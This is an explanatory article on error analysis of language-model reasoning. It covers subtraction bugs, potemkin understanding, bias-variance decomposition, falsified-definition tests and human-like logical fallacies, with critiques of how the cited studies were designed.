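# Error analysis of language-model reasoning: conceptual errors, cognitive biases and sensitivity to task context

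## What error analysis is and what it needs

Error analysis of language-model reasoning is the study of which wrong answers a model gives, under what conditions, and what process could have produced them. It complements benchmark testing, which scores a model by counting its right answers on a fixed set of questions. The method predates language models. Education researchers used it to find out what schoolchildren had misunderstood about arithmetic, and psychologists have long used mistakes to study how people judge and infer.

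A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in a first stage of training called pretraining. Developers usually follow this with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable replies, so that the model answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program then picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The program usually picks partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

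A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes how developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and how performance then improves as the model has room to write more. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Analysts can inspect it as well as the final answer, but it may not be a faithful record of the computation behind that answer.

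### Error rate and error composition

A model's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong. Its error composition is the way those wrong answers divide into types. Two models can agree on the first and differ widely on the second, as a near-tie in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) illustrates. The test asks models to detect money laundering and to name the scheme involved. Two of the models produced these outcomes over 3,753 cases:

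| Outcome | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| False alarm | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Missed case | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Detected, but wrong scheme named | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| No output | 10.4% | 38.7% |

The Qwen model's outputs were missing because the service running it rejected those requests over a mismatch in the amount of text allowed, not because of a reasoning failure. Without the unanswered cases, accuracy is about 17% for GPT-OSS-120B and 26% for Qwen3.5-27B, so the two models are no longer tied. This comparison is still rough, since the rejected requests may have been easier or harder than the rest.

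Failures that have little to do with the skill under test are common. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,000 wrong answers, sampled from 83 models and 35 datasets, into 17 categories. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, roughly 44% of the errors were miscalculations, miscounts or missing required elements, which are only weakly related to reasoning. Small models' failures can be even more concentrated in one type. In *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), every failure of Qwen2.5-3B was a wrong number in the right format, while nearly all of OLMoE-7B's failures consisted of extra text around the number.

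The mix of error types affects what a developer should do next. *KLEAR* (2026), a project on evaluating models in Korean, includes a breakdown of 5,808 wrong answers. About 59% were knowledge failures, in which the model lacked or misrecalled a fact, and 30% were application failures, in which it had the knowledge but did not apply it correctly to the case. Adding facts to the training data might reduce knowledge failures but do little about application failures.

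### The subtraction bug

Studies of pupils' arithmetic errors go back to the 1920s. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton made this work much more exact, borrowing the word "bug" from programming. A bug is a precisely defined fault in an otherwise correct procedure.

A pupil might always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top. For 52 − 37, the pupil takes 2 from 7 in the units column and 3 from 5 in the tens column, and writes 25 instead of 15. The same habit gives 45 instead of 35 for 81 − 46. But it gives the right answer, 41, for 64 − 23, because both top digits are already the larger ones.

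A single rule produces all three of the pupil's answers, including the correct one, and predicts the pupil's answers to new sums. For 15300 − 9522, it predicts 14222, the answer that *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) gives for this bug. A teacher who only counted marks would miss this rule, record one out of three and perhaps conclude that the pupil is careless.

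This predictive power separates a systematic error from a slip, an unintended lapse such as writing 7 − 3 = 5. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) counts an error as systematic if some procedure produces it, and attributes a bug to a pupil only when the bug generates the pupil's answers to an entire test, which is unlikely to happen by coincidence. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) reports that automated analysis of thousands of pupils' work eventually found 76 different subtraction bugs.

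Knowing the bug can change the diagnosis. One boy in the 1977 report had spent much of a school year with a teacher who thought his arithmetic was random. When a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and left out the units digit. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, he set up the sum correctly and got 3191. The teacher, who saw only the answer, took it as evidence that he also had trouble with word problems.

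Finding the right rule is hard because different bugs can give the same answer. Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, in which a computer imitates a pupil with a bug and teachers try to identify it. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13. After trying a few similar sums, they decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so 7 + 5 makes 12, and then 1 + 2 makes 3. On 21 + 39 their rule gives 51, but the computer's answer was 15. Adding up all the digits gives both of the computer's answers. The team's earlier test problems were too similar to the first example to expose the mistake.

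A rule that reproduces every answer still only describes the errors. VanLehn insists that bugs are a notation for errors, not an explanation of them, and that pupils sometimes switch from one bug to another in the middle of a test. To explain bugs, Brown and VanLehn proposed that a pupil who lacks a step of the procedure gets stuck and improvises a repair, so one gap in knowledge can lead to several different bugs. For example, a child who never learned to borrow might swap the two digits, which produces the bug above, or write a zero, so that 42 − 16 becomes 30.

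Young and O'Shea (1981) soon offered a rival account. They modelled subtraction as a set of condition-and-action rules, and reproduced children's errors by leaving out rules or adding ones that belong to other arithmetic tasks. On over 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors other than misremembered number facts. They also offered it as a simpler explanation of the errors that Brown and Burton had analysed, so the same wrong answers supported more than one theory of what the children were doing.

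### Conceptual errors, cognitive biases and task context

A conceptual error comes from misunderstanding or misapplying a concept rather than from a slip in carrying out a step. Suppose a model gives 9 as the median of 3, 9 and 4, and 1 as the median of 8, 1 and 5. It appears to take the middle item of the list without sorting it first. If so, it should still find the correct median of 2, 5 and 9, which are already in order, much as the pupil got 64 − 23 right.

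A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgement caused by something irrelevant. Suppose a model estimates a river's length at 700 kilometres after being asked whether it is longer than 200 kilometres, but at 2,400 kilometres after being asked whether it is longer than 5,000. The estimate has moved towards a number that carries no information about the river. Psychologists call this anchoring and documented it in people long before anyone tested a language model for it.

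Task context means the features of a question that can change without changing its correct answer or solution method, such as names, wording, format and familiarity. A model is sensitive to task context if, for example, it can work out how many apples Tom has left but fails when the same problem is about Maria's pencils.

The categories overlap. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, classes the effects of framing, order and content as cognitive biases and also treats them as robustness problems, meaning that performance changes under minor variations. The label "bias" adds a direction. An anchoring hypothesis predicts which way the estimate will move, whereas a hypothesis about sensitivity to names may predict only that accuracy will change.

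### Steps of an analysis

A useful hypothesis about a model's weakness specifies which errors the model will make. "The model is weak at subtraction" predicts only a low score. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) arrived at a much more specific hypothesis. They tested eight pretrained models on equal numbers of problems with positive and negative results. Nearly all the models could compute *a* − *b* when *a* was larger, but accuracy dropped sharply when *b* was larger. The typical error was the right magnitude without its minus sign, for example 5 as the answer to 3 − 8.

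The next step is to build matched pairs, two versions of a question that differ only in the feature under test. The form *a* − *b*, rather than the negative results, may have caused the models' errors. Jobanputra and colleagues tested this by rewriting *a* − *b* as −*b* + *a*, which changes the form but keeps both numbers and the correct answer. The pattern stayed the same, which is evidence against the form as the cause. They also used five prompt formats, so the result does not depend on one wording.

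The model then needs to answer each question several times. If a model answers each version of a question correctly 80% of the time, independently and regardless of wording, one answer per version will still produce one right and one wrong answer in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An analyst who picked out the pairs where the model got the original right and the variant wrong would find many examples even though the wording had no effect. Researchers also use statistical models that distinguish several answers to the same question from answers to different questions.

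Repetition has a further use. It lets the analyst separate consistent error from scatter. Hägele and colleagues, who took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments, write the decomposition as

error = bias² + variance

Here "bias" is a statistical term for how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers vary around that average. The inconsistent share of error is variance divided by total error. On a four-option question, a model that always chooses the same wrong option and a model that chooses evenly among the three wrong options both score zero. If error is the squared distance between the answer and the truth, with each option as a separate coordinate, both have an error of 2. The first model's error is all bias. The second has a squared bias of 4/3 and a variance of 2/3, so a third of its error is inconsistent.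 The inconsistent share can also rise while total error falls. In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions the inconsistent share stayed level or grew.

To count as a bug in Brown and Burton's sense, an error has to recur across different questions that call on the same faulty step, so repeating an error on a single question is not enough.

Coding the answers means assigning each one to a type, by rules that a second coder could apply. When there are thousands of answers, researchers often give this job to another language model. In the procedure of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, the coding model receives the question, any reference answer and, where available, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, finds the first major error in the wrong answer and gives that error a short label. Later steps group the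 labels into categories. When a different model was given the assigned category and a random alternative as a check, it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly lenient, since a random alternative will often be obviously wrong. A more reassuring result comes from one benchmark, where the procedure found a distribution of errors similar to the one human coders had reported for the same model.

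Finally, the analyst has to compare the favoured explanation with its rivals. A model that drops the minus sign would answer 5 to 3 − 8, but so would a model that takes the smaller digit from the larger, as the pupil did. Longer numbers can distinguish the two explanations. For 352 − 537, dropping the sign gives 185, while the pupil's rule gives 225. On numbers up to 999, OLMo-2-32B got about 14% of the negative results right, and about 97% once the researchers ignored the sign, which fits a dropped sign and not the pupil's rule. For Llama-3-70B, ignoring the sign raised accuracy from near zero to only 49%, which leaves half the answers unexplained. The finding does not extend to models in ordinary use, because the instruction-tuned versions of all eight models scored between 88% and 100% on the same kind of problem.

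A confound is an unintended difference between test conditions that could explain an experiment's result. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives an example from research on infants. In a 2007 study, babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. A second team of researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, babies preferred the puppet that pushed. The original study's lead author replied that the new scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

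Contamination is the presence of test questions, or descriptions of them, in a model's training data. It can inflate scores, and it also complicates comparisons within matched pairs of questions. If the training data contained the original question but not the rewritten one, a difference in accuracy between the two may come from memorization of the original rather than difficulty caused by the new wording.

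Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Young infants do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget inferred that they do not know it still exists. Later psychologists argued that the infants may know this but forget to search or be unable to coordinate the movements. A language model's wrong answer can likewise come from an awkward answer format or a length limit, although researchers disagree about how far the distinction applies to neural networks.

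## Defining a concept correctly and then misusing it

In a poem with an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explained this correctly. But when asked to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it wrote "soft". When then asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

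Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. They call the pattern potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades. A model shows this pattern when it passes a test that would demonstrate understanding in a person but then misuses the concept. The poem's other two lines ended in "frost" and "lost", which sound closer to "soft", so GPT-4o may simply have matched the wrong pair of lines, though one answer can't settle that. More broadly, the researchers claim that such failures are common and that they undermine the use of human exams to test models.

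### Keystone questions

In this argument, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that takes any text relevant to the concept and returns 1 if the text counts as valid and 0 if it does not. For the concept of a haiku, the texts include poems and proposed definitions. Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones.

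A teacher cannot check that a pupil's *f* agrees with *c* on every possible text, but a short exam can be enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that rules out all of these mistakes, so any *f* in *H* that agrees with *c* on the whole set must equal *c*.

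Suppose that people hold only three interpretations of "haiku", and compare them with one that a model might have:

| Syllables per line | Correct rule | Mistake: 5-8-5 | Mistake: any three lines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5-8-5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3-3-3 | no | no | yes | yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone by itself because people with either misunderstanding would accept it. The model rejects it and so passes the exam, but wrongly accepts the 3-3-3 poem. In the paper's terms, that wrong answer is a potemkin.

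Let *M* be the set of interpretations that models might have. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests of models if *M* = *H*. This condition is stricter than necessary, because keystones would also work if models had only some of the misunderstandings people have. They can fail when a model has a misunderstanding that no person has, because nobody designed the exam to catch it.

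A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an exam should still get about 95% on other questions of the same kind. But the score is no longer good evidence that the model can use the concept correctly elsewhere, for example in writing or in giving advice.

The formal argument also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, but a wrong answer may reflect random variation in the model's answers rather than a stable, mistaken *f*.

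### Four tasks on 32 concepts

To measure how often models can define a concept but not use it, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts comprised 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves. They then used three tasks to test whether the model could apply the concept:

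- **Classify:** decide whether an example is a true instance. The literary examples included entries from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples, and the examples of biases came from Reddit posts.
- **Generate:** write a new instance that meets extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity".
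- **Edit:** change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance. One such task is to fill in the missing part of a haiku.

Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. The potemkin rate is the error rate on the other tasks for concepts that the model had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

These three numbers are on different scales. Classification is a yes-or-no question, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The researchers doubled the error rate on this task to make 1 mean chance level:

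potemkin rate = 2 × share of wrong answers

An overall rate of 0.55 therefore means that 0.55 ÷ 2 = 27.5% of classifications were wrong and 72.5% were right. The other two tasks have no such guessing level, and a rate of 0.40 there means that 40% of responses were wrong. So the models made fewer errors in classifying than in generating or editing, although the published figures seem to show the opposite. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it gives for the seven models average 0.55.)

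A LessWrong critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that doubling makes the failures look larger and the tables harder to read. Its table overcorrects by halving all three columns, which gives about 20% for generating and editing when the true figure is 40%.

The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. Averaging the seven models' rates within each domain gives:

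| Domain | Classify (doubled) | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Models rarely failed to write an acceptable example of a psychological bias, but they did worst at spotting biases in Reddit posts. They were much better at classifying game theory examples than at writing them. A model that lacked the concepts in a domain should do badly on both tasks. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 judgements.

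### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might misuse a concept because its answers follow a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because they follow no single idea. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write five true and five false instances of every concept. In a separate query, they asked the model whether each of its examples was an instance. They call a model incoherent if, for example, it gives "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and later answers that they are not one. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a similar earlier study, in which GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text or images.

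The incoherence score is also doubled. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. On game theory, Claude scored 1.04, slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 1. This measure needs no human labels, so a disputed answer key can't explain the result. It is strong evidence that these two models had no single stable interpretation of many of the concepts. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we should expect such inconsistencies if a model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability.

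But incoherence does not explain all the failures. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the original seven, scored 0.04 for incoherence, which means it contradicted itself on about 2% of its examples. It still got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Either R1 was consistently mistaken about the concepts, or those tasks required something besides a grasp of the concept. The other two reasoning models that took the incoherence test, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, also scored fairly low, at 0.16 and 0.03.

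The researchers extended self-grading into an automated test that can start from any benchmark. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
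4. In separate queries, it grades these answers. It should accept the first kind and reject the second.

In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins in the original question. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but marked that answer wrong.

If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues count both as misunderstanding. They describe the resulting rate as a lower bound because wrong answers that the model accepts go unnoticed. The overall rate was 0.62, or 31% of gradings before doubling.

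The bound holds only if every disagreement is a conceptual error. A model that makes an arithmetic slip and catches it when grading has arguably shown that it understands the concept, but the slip still adds to the rate. The rate also rises when a model tries to insert an error, fails, and then correctly accepts the answer. Another reason for caution is that the incoherence scores and the automated test rank the models very differently, which should not happen if both measure the same weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the lower incoherence scores, 0.09, but the highest rate on the automated test, 0.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest incoherence score and the lowest automated rate, 0.36.

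### Whether a definition is a keystone for people

Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions as keystones because someone who can clearly define a haiku usually understands what one is. According to the LessWrong critique, however, students often memorize definitions for an exam without being able to apply them. John Anderson's 1983 psychological theory of how people acquire skills gives this objection some support. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark on investment reasoning, summarizes the theory as saying that recalling facts is not enough, and that people need practice to turn facts they can state into procedures they can carry out.

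This objection matters because of how the paper defines a keystone. If some people can define a concept but cannot use it, then a definition is not a keystone, and a model that fails in the same way has not shown a kind of misunderstanding that people don't have. The study could have tested this by giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly, but it has no such comparison group.

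The researchers instead offer examples of mistakes that they think people would not make. GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but when given sides of 7 and 2, it failed to name a possible length for the third. Any length between 5 and 9 would work. It is hard to imagine a person who understood the rule getting this wrong. But the researchers chose these examples to make the point, so we can't tell from them how many of the other failures are equally strange.

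Mancoridis and colleagues also tested a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. Models met this standard for 19% of the concepts they defined correctly, and for 40% of those where they also got four classifications right. The researchers call the improvement modest, but their standard is demanding. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

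### What else the tasks require

A person can understand a concept and still fail a task that requires another ability. Several of the literary concepts depend on sound. Completing a haiku requires counting syllables, and a Shakespearean sonnet needs rhyme and metre. Language models process text as tokens, which do not correspond to syllables or sounds, so a model may have the right rule but miscount, whereas a human poet can check the count on their fingers.

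The generation tasks had extra constraints, so a response could be a good example of the concept and still break one of the rules. A literary prompt could require a text with no adjectives, or one that starts with a one-syllable word. For psychological biases, a model had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third.

Game theory shows how much work a constraint can add. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, players choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, and neither can gain by changing them. One prompt required a game in which a player takes Action 1 with a given probability, say 0.3. That probability must leave the other player indifferent between two actions. If the other player's payoffs are *a* and *b* when the first player takes Action 1, and *c* and *d* when the first player takes Action 2, then

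0.3*a* + 0.7*c* = 0.3*b* + 0.7*d*

The payoffs *a* = 8, *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 5 work, since both sides equal 3.8. Finding them takes some algebra, and the model also had to choose the first player's payoffs. Many students who could define the equilibrium would need several attempts. But a game theorist might reasonably say that setting up this equation is part of understanding the concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task that counted towards their rates, plausibly because of demands like these.

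For the Reddit posts, three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the correct answer. A model that agreed with a lone dissenter would be marked wrong. Someone worried about a secretive partner may or may not be catastrophizing, depending on facts that the post leaves out. Such ambiguity could explain why models did so much worse on these posts than at writing their own examples, which can be clear-cut.

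These objections mean that a wrong answer on the three tasks may not be a sign of a missing concept. They are weaker against the incoherence results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and against simple cases like the triangle.

### Evidence from other tasks and newer models

A similar gap appears in mathematics. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind algebra textbook exercises it had failed because of conceptual errors. In most cases it did so accurately. For example, it correctly stated the Rational Root Theorem: if a fraction *p*/*q* in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then *p* divides the constant term and *q* divides the leading coefficient. But it accepted a version of the problem with the numerator and denominator swapped. Because the check covered only exercises GPT-4o had already failed, it shows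 that the gap exists but not how common it is. Gao and colleagues also found that training on concept-based questions could raise a small model's score on the textbook exercises by up to 9.3 percentage points.

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates should not be read as estimates for current models. Later studies use different tasks, so they can show whether some gap remains but not whether it has shrunk on the original benchmark. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge individual answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. On one kind of question, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93% to 96% of answers correctly, but their listing scores were 26 points lower for GPT-5.1 and 8 points lower for Opus. Both models had a large gap on programming questions. The researchers switched reasoning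 off, so the results may not apply to how people normally use these models on hard problems.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens potemkin understanding to the "knowing-doing gap" in AI agents, which can describe a good action without taking it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) measured such a gap in a game in which competing sellers choose locations. Under standard conditions, GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy about 30% of the time but never carried it out. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one of the five conditions it described and carried out correct strategies at the same low rate, 25.9%, though not necessarily in the same cases.

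### Definitions with a missing part

The studies above mostly assume that models can recognize a good definition. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested this assumption on 4,618 definitions from an international standard. A program falsified each definition by either deleting a phrase (2,678 cases) or replacing words with related ones (1,940 cases). The models then had to classify each original and falsified definition as correct or incorrect.

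| Model | Reasoning | Correct definitions accepted | Falsified definitions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | off | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A model that rejected every definition would average 50%. Most of the models scored not far above that, because they rejected most of the correct definitions as well as nearly all the false ones. The prompt may be partly responsible, because the version printed in the paper has a place for the definition but not for the term it defines. If the models did not see the term, they had to guess it before they could judge the definition.

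Ejaz and colleagues examined 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive "until a failure occurs in a primary element". The falsified version stopped at "occurs". GPT-5.2 accepted it, explaining that the spare element takes over when the primary one fails. It had supplied the missing part from its own knowledge. Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, a way of moving data in a computer's memory. It accepted a falsified definition that omitted where the data goes, but mentioned main memory in its explanation.

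This is close to the reverse of potemkin understanding. The models had the relevant knowledge, which made them more likely to overlook a fault in the text, much as a person who knows a phrase well may not notice a missing word. In a sample of 50 falsified definitions that Opus accepted, 62% of its explanations identified or discussed the fault.

The 78 cases are weak evidence that reasoning itself does harm. The four models without reasoning rejected between 62% and 84% of correct definitions, so almost any text would probably have been rejected by at least one of them. In a fairer comparison, of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on and off, reasoning barely changed how many falsified definitions the model rejected and doubled the share of correct definitions it accepted.

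Some of the shortened definitions may also be acceptable. All six models missed the fault in 69 falsified definitions, and 62 of these had a phrase deleted. One described a conversational system as interactive, with an interaction that "resembles a human dialog", but left out that the interaction is between the user and the system. Ejaz and colleagues concede that people would probably also find this omission hard to spot.

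## Logic problems: human fallacies, premise order and believable conclusions

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for errors that no person would make, but research on logical reasoning often tests whether language models commit common human fallacies, which are conclusions that seem to follow from their premises but do not. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a formal theory of human reasoning to predict a specific wrong answer to each of 383 problems, then gave the problems to 38 models.

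### Reasoning as answering a question

According to the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"), people treat a premise that contains several alternatives as a question. They treat the next premise as an answer, keep the alternatives that match it best and drop the others, sometimes too early. Take these two premises:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
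- Sally has a king.

Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In the human data that Richardson and colleagues cite, 60% of people accept that it does. The theory explains this answer as follows:

1. The first premise raises a question: is this the ace-and-king situation or the queen-and-jack situation?
2. "Sally has a king" matches part of the ace-and-king situation and no part of the other.
3. The reasoner treats this as a complete answer and drops the queen-and-jack situation.
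4. Mary has an ace in the only situation left, so the reasoner concludes that she has one.

The mistake is in step 3. Suppose that John has a queen, Peter has a jack, Sally has a king and Mary has no ace. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion is false. A reasoner who asked whether Sally could also have a king when John has a queen and Peter has a jack would not rule out that possibility, and so would avoid the fallacy.

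The same steps often lead to correct answers. Given "If there is an ace, there is a king", a reasoner asks whether there is an ace and a king or no ace. The reasoner takes "There is an ace" as the answer that there are both, and correctly concludes that there is a king. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) predicted that if good and bad reasoning come from the same steps, a model that learns to imitate good human reasoning should also pick up the fallacies.

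Researchers tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems based on examples in a book about a theory that predicts human fallacies. GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on 18% of the problems and GPT-4 on 34%, although GPT-4 also gave more correct answers (64%, up from 56%). These percentages imply that predicted fallacies made up about 11 of GPT-3's 27 wrong answers and 21 of GPT-4's 22. The problem set was small and included classic puzzles that were probably in the models' training data, and all three models came from one company.

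### Generating new problems

The later study, whose authors include Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, replaced the book's examples with problems written by a program. The program randomly altered simple templates, for instance by adding a negation or another alternative. It kept a problem only if the theory predicted a definite conclusion that did not follow from the premises. The researchers generated 400 problems and removed 17 that failed these conditions.

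The program then put each problem in one of 12 mostly fanciful settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory where "cosmic dust is transmuting", so a model was unlikely to have seen the problem before. The task in each prompt was to state what followed, with a warning that the answer might be nothing.

In one problem, an astronomer reports two findings:

- Either moon 2 is invisible to the naked eye, or it is visible.
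- Either asteroid B is visible, or moon 2 is visible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because the first premise is always true and the second would be true if only asteroid B were visible. The theory predicts this error because "moon 2 is visible" is the only alternative that appears in both premises. But a model that repeated the statement the premises share would give the same answer without treating anything as a question. Richardson and colleagues themselves observed that models often fixate on repeated objects.

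For scoring, GPT-4.1-mini translated each answer into logical notation without seeing the premises. Software then checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises and, separately, whether the theory predicted it. Any conclusion that followed counted as correct, so a model could be right by restating a premise or by answering that nothing follows. The accuracy scores therefore favor cautious answers, and a low score means that a model often drew conclusions that did not follow.

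### Fallacies as a share of errors

On average, the models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Richardson and colleagues compared these results with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used the rating as a rough measure of capability. It had almost no relation to accuracy on the logic problems (*r* = 0.004). It did correlate with the fallacy rate, which they define as

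fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy ÷ all wrong answers

The correlation was ρ = 0.360, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of models were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. If there were no real relation, a correlation at least this strong would occur less than 3% of the time. The relation is still loose, as the rating accounts for about 13% of the variation in the fallacy rate in a straight-line fit. The researchers found a similar trend with estimates of the computing power used in training, which were available for 19 of the models.

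A higher fallacy rate does not have to mean more fallacies. Here are two invented models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 30 |
| Predicted fallacies | 15 | 12 |
| Fallacy rate | 25% | 40% |

The stronger model makes half as many errors and slightly fewer fallacies. Fallacies make up a larger share of its errors only because its other errors fell faster, from 45 to 18. In the real data, higher-rated models did not make fewer errors overall, but Richardson and colleagues also found no significant relation between a model's rating and fallacies as a share of all its answers. The evidence therefore supports a change in the composition of errors, but not the stronger claim that better models commit more human fallacies.

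The test conditions also discouraged careful reasoning. The published sample prompts included an instruction to answer immediately, and reasoning models could use at most 2,400 tokens for thinking. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often current models commit these fallacies when allowed to reason at length.

### Reversing the premises

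The order of premises doesn't affect what follows from them. If the erotetic theory is right, though, it should affect what people conclude, because a statement can only serve as an answer if a question has already been raised. Suppose people learn that a hand contains either an ace and a queen or a king and a jack, and then that it contains an ace. Most conclude that there is a queen, although the hand could contain an ace, a king and a jack. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report that fewer people make this mistake if they hear about the ace first.

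Richardson and colleagues looked for the same effect in models. They took the problems on which a model had committed a predicted fallacy, reversed the order of the premises, and measured the share of its answers that became correct. This share was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it ranged from 20% to 88% across all the models. By their test, the drop in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

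Richardson and colleagues report no rerun in the original order, so these figures lack a baseline and the size of the real effect is unknown. Because the model answers each version of a problem only once, some fallacies would disappear even if the researchers asked the same questions again in the original order. If a model committed the fallacy half the time on every problem, whatever the order, reversal would still seem to block about 50% of its fallacies.

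Their significance test does not solve this problem. The published result for GPT-4.5 matches a comparison between 25 fallacies in the original order and the 8 of those 25 that remained after reversal, both out of 383 problems. The second count cannot exceed the first, because it leaves out any new fallacies that the reversed order produced on other problems. A fairer test would run every problem several times in both orders and compare the total number of fallacies.

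The same calculation implies about 90 fallacies for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 2 for o1-mini, so o1-mini's 50% in the reversal test is one answer out of two.

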